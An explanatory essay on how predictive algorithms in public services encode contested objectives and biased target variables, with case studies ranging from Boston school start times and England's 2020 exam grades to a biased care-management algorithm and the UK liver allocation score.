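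In this model, a public-spirited planner who designs the whole system wants the most accurate predictions available, however much she cares about equality. Her values affect only the cut-offs. If that is right, people can argue about values when they set the cut-offs and leave them out of training. But the planner must know how her records differ from real productivity. In the model, she corrects for the difference using her own beliefs about the bias, which a real official may not have.

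Regulating someone else's system is harder. If the regulator bans the use of group membership, a prejudiced employer can screen out members of the group using other characteristics that are more common among them. Banning those characteristics too would make unprejudiced employers' predictions worse. Rambachan and colleagues find that full disclosure of the data, the training procedure and the decision rule solves this problem. The regulator can then see which characteristics predict productivity, let employers use all of them, and require prejudiced and unprejudiced employers to follow the same rule.

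In their analysis of regulation, Rambachan and colleagues assume that unprejudiced employers want exactly what society wants, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A more important limitation for contested goals is that the whole model takes society's weights as given. It can describe a conflict between an operator and the public, but it can't help when members of the public disagree with each other.

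### Boston's school start times

Boston's public was divided in 2017. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT had won the school district's competition to redesign its bus system. *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019) describes their algorithm, which searches for the best routes and bell times under objectives that people give it and does not learn from examples. Calculating the exact bus cost of every possible timetable would have taken too long, so they used a simpler estimate as a proxy.

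Besides saving money, the district wanted teenagers to start later, because research suggests that early starts harm their sleep and health. It also wanted young children home before dark, good start times for pupils with special needs, and a fairer spread of start times between racial groups. The new timetable came out in December. WBUR (2017) reported that 105 of the city's 125 schools would get new times, and some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15.

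More than 80 people signed up to complain at a school committee meeting. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) quotes a single mother of five who already couldn't afford after-school care. She asked who would pay for it if school finished earlier. An online petition gathered over 8,000 signatures. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan. His letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, said the plan would have supported academic success but had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

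Privileged families defending their good start times explain at most part of the opposition. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, came close to seeing it that way. He had first co-signed an article that blamed the city's political process. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that the researchers later showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of them white, in a school system where about 15% of families are. But the Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) notes that two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the plan, because poorer households are less able to rearrange their days.

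Even the plan's effect on equality depends on what one counts. Under the old timetable, a start between 8 and 9 was the most common only for white students, and just 39% of them had one. Under the new plan, about 54% of students in every major group would have had one, which is more equal and better for every group. But Chang, discussing elementary schools, also reported that 10% of white, 27% of Latino and 31% of Black students started before 8. The plan would have raised this to just under half in each group, making elementary schools more equal by having more pupils in every group start early.

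The district kept the new bus routes, which removed about 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It dropped the new bell times, which could have saved as much as $15 million more.

After Boston's plan failed, San Francisco changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), Delarue, Martin and Zhen Lian helped the city make the change and gave principals, parents and administrators tools to explore the trade-offs themselves. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, conclude that Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded. That may well be part of the reason, but Martin helped build both systems, and two cities are too few to separate the effect of the tools from other differences. The Regulatory Review acknowledges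 that Boston's plan may have been unacceptable to too many families, however well it was explained.

### England's 2020 exam grades

Boston's families could protest before the timetable took effect, but pupils in England in 2020 learned how a formula had affected their grades only when they opened their results. The pandemic had stopped them from sitting their exams, and the government told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to award grades in roughly the same proportions as in earlier years. Teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. Teachers are usually generous, and their grades that year would have raised the share of A-levels (the exams that decide university places) at A or A* from about 25% to 38%.

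For all but small classes, Ofqual used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. Its formula started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years, adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous pupils, and assigned the resulting grades in order of rank. Suppose one pupil in 25 has usually failed the subject at a school, and this year's class of 25 did about as well in earlier exams as previous classes. The pupil ranked last then fails because of previous pupils' results, even if her teacher was sure she would get a C.

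The formula kept the national distribution of grades close to that of previous years, as the government had asked. But when the results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Ofqual had relied partly or wholly on the teachers' grades for small classes, where past results are a poor guide, and private schools have more small classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives. Pupils demonstrated outside the Department for Education, and some prepared legal challenges. On 17 August pupils received their teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told Members of Parliament in September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a system.

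The government changed the weight it gave to two legitimate aims. Nobody knew what each pupil would have scored, and the government learned nothing new about the pupils' ability in those four days. It had also known all along that the teachers' grades were high. One aim was to keep grades stable, which is fair to people from other years who compete for the same university places and jobs. The other was to be fair to the pupil who thinks she should not be failed because of her school's record. Better data on past results would have made the formula more accurate, but it would still have used that record to grade her.

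### Amsterdam's Smart Check and the fairness measures

Amsterdam tried much harder to build fairness into its objective. Its Smart Check model scored each new welfare application on how likely it was to deserve an investigation. According to a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw (2025), the city followed most of the advice on responsible AI. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal where people come from. They chose a type of model whose scores they could explain, and they consulted outside experts.

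They also had to define a fair model. They compared several measures and gave priority to those for wrongful flags, which test whether people with nothing wrong in their applications are equally likely to be investigated whatever their background. The model failed early tests because it wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often. The developers then reweighted the training data so that rare combinations, such as migrants whom past investigators had cleared, counted for more. This weakened the link the model made between the group and wrongdoing, and largely removed the bias in tests.

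In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. The model was biased again, but this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have sent more people for investigation than the city's caseworkers did, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

Amsterdam could not have satisfied every fairness measure at once, because common measures conflict when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants from the north of a city have made an error, compared with 100 of 1,000 from the south. If the model catches half the errors in each area, and half its flags in each area are correct, it flags 200 northerners, 100 of them wrongly, and 100 southerners, 50 of them wrongly. Of the 800 northerners with correct applications, 12.5% face a needless investigation,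 compared with 5.6% of the 900 southerners with correct applications. If the model catches the same share of errors in both areas and its flags are equally reliable, it will wrongly flag different shares of the people with correct applications, unless the two areas have the same error rate or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

How much this matters depends on what the flag leads to. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) consider diabetes screening in *Designing equitable algorithms*. They assume that screening helps anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. With accurate risk estimates, a doctor who screens everyone above that level screens 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, she would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test that would help them,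 and some white patients would have a test that does them more harm than good.

The screening example has a clear answer because the patient and the doctor want the same thing. A welfare investigation helps the city but burdens the applicant, so an accurate risk estimate doesn't settle how high the risk should be before the city investigates. Limited budgets create a similar difficulty. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a programme that pays for rides to court so that people aren't jailed for missing their hearings. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. A programme that prevents as many missed hearings as possible would spend more of its money on white residents, while one that offers rides to equal shares of both groups would prevent fewer missed hearings.

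Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advises the city on behalf of welfare clients, opposed the project before the pilot began. Its members did not want the city to score people who were asking for help as possible wrongdoers. The developers could reduce the difference in how the model treated migrants and Dutch nationals, but even a perfectly equal model would have scored people this way.

### The Universal Credit test

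The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a similar use of machine learning on a national scale. According to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model helps select which claims to review for Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The department says that staff will always make the decision on a selected claim, and that its reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. It also says it would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

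The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that earlier tools from the department disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from outside the UK. It also reports that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. If so, 79 of every 100 people reviewed go through a process that can be long and stressful even though their payments were correct.

A better model could reduce that number, but by how much depends on what the department wants. Suppose the model doubled the share of reviews that find an error, to 42%. The department could find the same 21 errors with 50 reviews, and only 29 people with correct payments would be reviewed. Or it could continue to do 100 reviews and find 42 errors, but 58 people with correct payments would be reviewed. Claimants would probably prefer 50 reviews and the Treasury 100, and both plans are on the Pareto frontier. The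 department's promise that staff will make the final decision does not settle which plan to choose, because the review itself harms those 58 people.

### Do explicit objectives help?

Officials made trade-offs like these long before they had algorithms. Someone who sets school start times by hand also trades children's sleep for savings on buses, but never has to write down how much lost sleep a given saving justifies. Defenders of explicit objectives argue that writing this down lets other people see the choice and challenge it.

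The Boston case partly supports them. Ito reports that the cost of a new timetable had been so hard to calculate that the district could barely consider one. Once the algorithm could estimate it, officials could see that the old, unequal start times were a choice. Families saw much less. The district's consultation reached about 10,000 people, but it did not make clear how their own start times might change or let them try the model. The Boston Globe published a simulation only after the plan had been abandoned. Ito thinks most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood its aims, but nobody tested that, and a parent who understood the aims might still have been unable to leave work at 1:30.

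Openness can also make a conflict worse. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) concluded that the algorithm had, if anything, fuelled the dispute, since few parents had previously thought about the link between bell times and teenage sleep. Almost everyone can support a timetable that is "healthy, fair and affordable", but that support can fade when they learn how much of each they will get. Vagueness sometimes lets people with different values work together, as Boettger and Greer argue in their defence of contradictory goals. But vagueness also tends to protect whoever benefits from the current arrangement, which in Boston included the families who already had good start times.

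In England the national target was public from the spring, but pupils could not see what it meant for them until results day. In a normal year, examiners also look at earlier years' results when they decide how many marks earn an A. Few pupils complain, partly because each grade depends on a paper that the pupil wrote. The 2020 formula made the same concern for stable grades obvious, and the public rejected it. That counts in favour of explicit objectives, but publishing worked examples in April, such as a pupil who fails because of her school's past results, might have started the argument while there was still time to choose another approach.

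The best evidence for the defence comes from Amsterdam. Because the city had defined a wrongful flag and counted such flags for each group, it could see within months that the pilot was failing. Caseworkers can be biased for years without anyone measuring it. But the definitions did not help the Participation Council, whose objection did not correspond to any quantity in the model. An explicit objective makes it easier to argue about what it includes, but people who care about something else may find it harder to be heard once the discussion is about percentages.

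The public cannot yet check the trade-off for Universal Credit. The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. This concern is reasonable, since people who know what a model looks for can change what they report. But Rambachan and colleagues' model calls for full disclosure to the regulator, so the department could show everything to an independent auditor and keep the criteria from the public. It could still publish its error rates for each group. It could also publish a trade-off weight, the number of people with correct payments it is willing to review for each error it finds, since this would be of very little use to a fraudster.

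## Target variables that measure the wrong thing

According to Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), the UK Department for Work and Pensions has used a fraud-detection algorithm for Universal Credit whose target variable was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, whereas inaccuracies include honest mistakes. A model that predicted inaccuracies perfectly could still lead to investigations of people who had misread a form. If disabled claimants find the form harder to fill in, they would face more investigations even if they committed no more fraud than anyone else. Published error rates for Universal Credit would therefore be useful only to readers who know what the department counts as an error.

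### When a perfect prediction ranks people wrongly

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most. Need is the construct, Y*. The hospital has no measure of need, so it uses a model that predicts each patient's medical costs, Y. We assume the model is never wrong. In group A, costs equal need. People in group B find it harder to get appointments, so their costs are 70% of group A's at the same level of need.

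The hospital admits everyone with predicted costs of at least 10. A patient from group A gets in with a need of 10, but a patient from group B, whose costs are 0.7 times her need, must have a need of 10/0.7, or about 14.3. Someone from group B with a need of 13 has costs of 9.1, so the hospital turns her away while admitting healthier people from group A.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, define a biased label along these lines. Let s be the score from the best possible model of Y, one that uses people's group as well as their other data. Y is a biased label if

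E[Y* | s, A] ≠ E[Y* | s, B],

which means that people from the two groups with the same score differ in their average need. In the hospital, the averages at a score of 10 are 10 and 14.3.

The harm comes from the difference between the groups. If everyone's costs were 70% of their need, the model would rank all the patients correctly, and the hospital would only have to lower its cut-off to 7.

### The care-management algorithm

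The best-documented case of label bias closely resembles this example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems try to reserve them for the patients who will benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year.

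The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

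At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

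Both findings can be true because Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to discrimination by doctors and patients' mistrust of them. They also cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when a Black doctor offered it.

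To measure how much this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model probably could not achieve this increase, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted.

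The doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the target variable. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

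| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Although all three models predict all three outcomes fairly well, the model trained on chronic conditions selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs.

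The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label from future costs to an index that combined health and costs, leaving the rest of the method unchanged, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the test measured health. This was also a first experiment on existing records, so it can't show whether patients selected using the new index would get better care.

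### The insurer's objection

An insurer might reply that the algorithm worked as intended, because the programme was meant at least in part to save money and the algorithm predicted spending accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) describes the underlying decision as whether to prioritise lower costs or better access to care, which sounds like a dispute over the goal rather than a mistake.

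Whether the insurer is right depends on how it will use the prediction. If it is setting next year's budget, it needs to know what patients will cost, so predicting costs introduces no label bias, however unequal the spending is. But this algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and costs were a poor measure of those needs.

Total costs were a poor target even for an insurer that cared only about money. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. It can do little about the cost of a planned hip replacement. Avoidable costs are therefore a better target for this insurer. In the table, switching to them raises the selected patients' share of all avoidable costs from 18.7% to 21.5%, and the proportion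 of selected patients who are Black from 14.1% to 21.0%. A large part of the racial disparity thus did not help the insurer save money either.

Changing again, from avoidable costs to chronic conditions, raises the share of Black patients to 26.7% but lowers the share of avoidable costs to 18.2%. Here the insurer and the patients may well want different things, and no better measurement will settle whose goal should count. (None of these targets measures how much the programme would help a particular patient, which is a separate problem.)

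### What such tools predict now

Predicting patients' future medical costs is still a common strategy for care management, according to Coots, Linn and colleagues' *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024). Some programmes use other targets. UC Davis Health in California has a model that predicts emergency visits and hospital stays over the next 12 months. For *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025), its staff compared the predictions with what happened to patients of different races, genders and neighbourhoods. A Medicaid programme (public insurance for people on low incomes) described in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) used a score that predicts the same events over six months.

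Two examples are too few to show how far the industry has moved. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) cites a survey across 16 states in which 84% of health insurers reported using AI or machine learning, for purposes such as detecting fraud and approving treatment in advance. This figure doesn't show what the models predict.

Emergency visits are also biased, possibly in the opposite direction. In the data that Obermeyer and colleagues used, Black patients made more emergency visits a year than white patients (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94). Someone who can't get an appointment may go to an emergency room with a problem that a family doctor could have treated. A model trained to predict emergency visits might then overestimate how ill she is, though she may still be a good candidate for a programme that helps people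 find regular care.

A target can also be too narrow. Doctors use heart-risk scores to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. An early one, the Framingham Risk Score, predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A patient at high risk of heart failure could therefore get a low score. Coots and colleagues report that the American Heart Association's newer equations include heart failure.

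### Why test data cannot reveal the fault

The manufacturer would not have found the bias by testing its cost predictions more thoroughly. Two cities could have identical medical records, with patients from group B costing 30% less than patients from group A. Group B's patients might be healthier in the first city, but just as ill and getting less care in the second. Any test that uses only these records will give the same result in both cities, however many patients it includes, but the model ranks people correctly by need only in the first.

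The same is true of fairness measures that use costs as the outcome. The care-management algorithm appeared to treat Black patients fairly when fairness was measured by cost. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

Developers who check a model only against costs may make its bias worse. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a cost model without race on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released in place of confidential records. At the same score, white patients cost more than Black patients. A developer might try to fix this difference by adding race to the model. When Mhasawade and colleagues did so, costs became about equal at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients widened.

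The hospital example shows why. Suppose a patient from each group has a need of 10 and their medical records are identical. The patient from group A will cost 10 and the other patient will cost 7. If the groups are the same size, a model that isn't given their group will predict about 8.5 for both and correctly rank them equally. A model that is given their group will predict both costs exactly and rank the patient from group A first.

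A model can learn a person's group from other inputs too. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses this for models that score written applications. Suppose past reviewers scored men half a point too high relative to women, and changing an application's feminine details to masculine ones raises the probability that the applicant is male from 30% to 80%. If the reviewers' error depends only on gender, this change will add 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25 points of bias to the predicted score. Removing the details that reveal gender would reduce this effect, but may also remove useful information about the applicant.

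### Arrests and crime

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse when the label is biased. Developers often use all the data they have because they assume it can only help. The paper's main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain people who are awaiting trial. A judge wants to know whether the person is likely to commit a crime, but developers train the models on arrests, and the police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. In Seattle, researchers found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

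Suppose the police arrested Dan and Eli twice each last year. In Dan's neighbourhood they make an arrest for half of all offences, and in Eli's for a fifth, so Dan probably committed about 4 offences and Eli about 10. People with unusually many offences tend to commit fewer the next year, so assume that Dan will commit 4 again and Eli 7. We should expect 4 × 0.5 = 2 arrests for Dan and 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 for Eli. A model that uses where they live will correctly predict more arrests for Dan, and the judge will wrongly conclude that he is more likely to offend. A model that uses only their past arrests will give them the same score, which is less accurate about arrests but closer to the truth about crime.

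Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general condition. Let X be the features already in the model, and let Z be a feature that the developers might add. Adding Z makes predictions of the construct worse if, on average over X,

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In words, among people with the same X, a higher Z goes with a higher target variable but a lower construct, or the reverse. In the example, heavier policing goes with more future arrests but fewer future offences among people with the same number of past arrests. The proof uses mean squared error and assumes that each unit of Z changes the prediction by the same amount. Under that assumption, Z also does harm if it is unrelated to Y* once X is known but still changes the prediction of Y. If the target variable differs from the construct only by independent random error, the usual advice to add more information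 generally holds.

The developers can calculate the first covariance from their records, but the second involves Y*, which they don't have. To see how much this matters, the researchers took 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on the same data plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The records showed real later arrests but not who had committed new crimes, so the researchers simulated new crimes under different assumptions. The model without location identified future offenders better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record. The model with location did better when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

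Arrest records can't show which assumption is right. Dan and Eli's case makes the first one plausible, but the police may patrol some districts heavily because more crime happens there. Anyone who leaves location out therefore needs an argument about how policing works in that county.

The researchers had better evidence on health care, where they could use chronic conditions as a second measure. They trained two models on the synthetic patient data to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographic details such as race, sex and age. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The comparison removed 22 predictors at once, so it does not show which of them made the larger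 model worse.

### Checking a target against other measures

Psychologists have several tests of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. Coston adapts one of them to algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The test is whether the algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than one it should not predict. For university admissions, the acceptable outcomes might be good grades and employment after graduation, and the unacceptable one might be the applicant's race or gender.

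Suppose the algorithm's average loss is 0.16 for grades, 0.19 for employment and 0.24 for gender, after its scores are adjusted to fit each outcome as well as possible. It passes the test for gender because it predicts gender worse than it predicts grades or employment. If its loss for race is 0.18, it fails for race because it predicts race better than it predicts employment. The full test also allows for chance, so a small sample can make a sound algorithm fail. In Coston's own admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race.

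The care-management algorithm would probably have passed a test of whether its score predicted race. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average white patient at the 50th, so the score was a very weak predictor of race. The averages should have been further apart, because Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Coston recommends using the test together with other checks of validity.

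Researchers found the bias by comparing the score with a second measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating health care models before use, sets three conditions for such a measure. It must not be calculated from the label or the data behind the label. A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. It must also come from outside the model's training data. If no available measure meets all three, *RISED* treats the audit as informative only, and the model neither passes nor fails until someone finds one that does.

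An audit also finds bias only between the groups it compares. When *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) re-examined the care-management data, training on health instead of costs again reduced the gap between Black and white patients. But the model trained on costs also overestimated women's chronic conditions relative to men's by 0.73 of a condition, an error that an audit of race alone would have missed. The model trained on health did not make this error.

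All these checks need another measure, and that measure may be wrong in the same way as the label. Chronic conditions appear in a patient's records only after a doctor has diagnosed them, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. In the hospital example, patients at the cut-off had needs of 10 in group A and 14.3 in group B. If doctors record all of group A's illness but only 80% of group B's, group B's recorded need will be 11.4, and the audit will show a gap of 14% instead of 43%. If they record only 70%, both groups will have a recorded need of 10, and the audit will show no bias. Comparing several labels won't help either if access to care distorts all of them by the same amount.

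When there is no good second measure, an auditor can test a range of assumptions, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) suggests for criminal risk scores. For the hospital, she might assume that group B's costs are between 60% and 90% of group A's at equal need. The need at which a group B patient qualifies would then be between 11.1 and 16.7. The cut-off disadvantages group B throughout the assumed range, but the auditor still needs some evidence that the true percentage is within it.

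Sometimes researchers can measure the construct more directly in a sample of people. Coots and colleagues trained a diabetes model on a national health survey that both tested people's blood and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. The test can detect diabetes that no doctor has diagnosed, so the label depends much less on access to care. Crime is harder to measure directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that some neighbourhoods got more tickets than others for the same amount of speeding. But phone data can't reveal most burglaries or assaults, and the police never learn about many of them.

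## Predictions that do not serve the decision

The patients with the greatest needs may not be the ones who benefit most from extra care. Weekly phone calls from a nurse may do a great deal for someone with badly managed diabetes, but very little for someone with equally great needs who has an incurable disease and already sees three specialists. Autor (2025), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, points out that developers of care-management tools assume that need and benefit go together. Choosing patients is purely a matter of prediction if that assumption is true, but otherwise even a perfect prediction of need can put patients in the wrong order.

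### High risk and high benefit

Suppose a school can give a mentor to one of two students. Mia has an 80% risk of dropping out, mostly because her family is about to move to another city, and a mentor would lower the risk to 78%. Noah has a 40% risk because he is failing mathematics, and a mentor would lower it to 20%. A model that predicts dropout will correctly rank Mia first, but a mentor would lower Noah's risk by ten times as much. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of students to show that good predictions can lead to bad decisions.

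Let r be a person's risk of a bad outcome without help, and k the share of that risk that the help would remove. The benefit is k × r. If k is the same for everyone, ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. In the example, k is 2.5% for Mia and 50% for Noah, so the two rankings differ.

Ordinary records do not contain k, because each past student either had a mentor or did not, and nobody saw what would have happened otherwise. To estimate it, researchers need an experiment or another fair comparison of people who did and did not get help. Even r can be hard to learn from records if people were already getting help. Wang and colleagues describe a model of hospital readmissions that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had lowered their risk. A hospital that used the score to decide who could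 do without intensive care would have endangered patients with asthma.

For some decisions, k does not matter. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella has no effect on the rain. In 2015 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues called such cases "prediction policy problems" and argued that they are common and important. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real policy problem of this kind.

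### The UK liver score

The UK's score for allocating donated livers avoids the mistake in the mentor example because it is meant to predict benefit, not just risk. But it leaves out part of the benefit. Economists use the term "omitted payoff" for a consequence that matters to the decision but is missing from the target variable.

Since March 2018, computers have matched most livers from donors who died of brain injuries to named adults anywhere in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives its aims as gaining more years of life from the livers and reducing deaths among people waiting. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the Transplant Benefit Score uses facts about the donor and the patient to predict the patient's survival over the next five years with and without the transplant. The difference between the two predictions is the patient's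 benefit, and the patient with the highest score is offered the liver.

Suppose patient X would live 2 years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while patient Y would live 1 year without one and 6 years with one.

| Patient | Years without transplant | Years with transplant | Gain within five years | Full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 30 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 28 |
| Y | 1 | 6 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |

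The score ranks Y first, although X would gain 23 more years. Extending the score's horizon beyond seven years would put X first. More accurate predictions would not help, since every number in the table is already correct.

Real scores show the same pattern. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) quotes research in which older patients who were not ill enough for the waiting list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with urgent disease. The researchers modelled scores from the records of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, supplemented with synthetic data. The median benefit was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, though the two groups were equally ill by three standard measures.

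Almost all of this difference came from the predictions of survival without a transplant, which were 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. With a transplant, the predictions were 1,599 and 1,573 days. Both are close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826 days, so the score can hardly reflect that a 30-year-old may live for decades more.

The predictions may also be wrong. When patients get a liver quickly, no one can observe how long they would have lived without it, and the people who wait longest may differ from them in ways the data do not capture. This problem is separate from the five-year limit, and better data could reduce it.

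One reason to limit the number of years counted is that long forecasts are less reliable. The British Liver Trust notes that doctors find it hard to predict how long someone will live after a transplant, and a 30-year forecast would be much less certain than a five-year one. Counting every year would also strongly favour young people, which some would consider unfair to a 62-year-old who is about to die. The charity describes three goals that the NHS considered: need, utility and benefit. A scheme based on need gives the liver to the sickest patient, Y, while one based on utility gives it to the patient who will live longest afterwards, X. The NHS chose benefit as a balance between the two, but whether benefit favours X or Y depends on how many years it counts.

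*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. Mortality also became more equal across age groups, as more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Later figures are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly. A patient like X would count as a success in these figures if she lived for a year, so they can't show whether the scheme gains more years of life overall.

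NHS Blood and Transplant has since reviewed the scheme. The charity PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, its September 2025 statement on the draft review, supports the recommendations that the new score be based on need, including quality of life, and not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also supports the recommended appeals process, but complains that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would follow.

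A score based on need would be easier to explain and would depend less on long-term forecasts. But it would not necessarily help X, who is less urgently ill than Y. X's claim depends on the years after the transplant, which a score based only on need would not count.

### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail is closer to the umbrella. Detaining a defendant before trial almost completely removes the risk that they will miss a court date, so k is near 100% for everyone, and detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most missed hearings. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used about 758,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013 to test whether a model could choose whom to detain better than judges did. They trained it mainly on failure to appear in court, since New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

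Bail records show whether released defendants came to court, but not whether detained defendants would have. This is the problem of selective labels, in which past decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data. Lenders have the same problem because they never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid a loan. In bail cases, a judge may have detained someone for a reason not in the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom. A model that treats this person as no riskier than released defendants with similar records will underestimate the risk.

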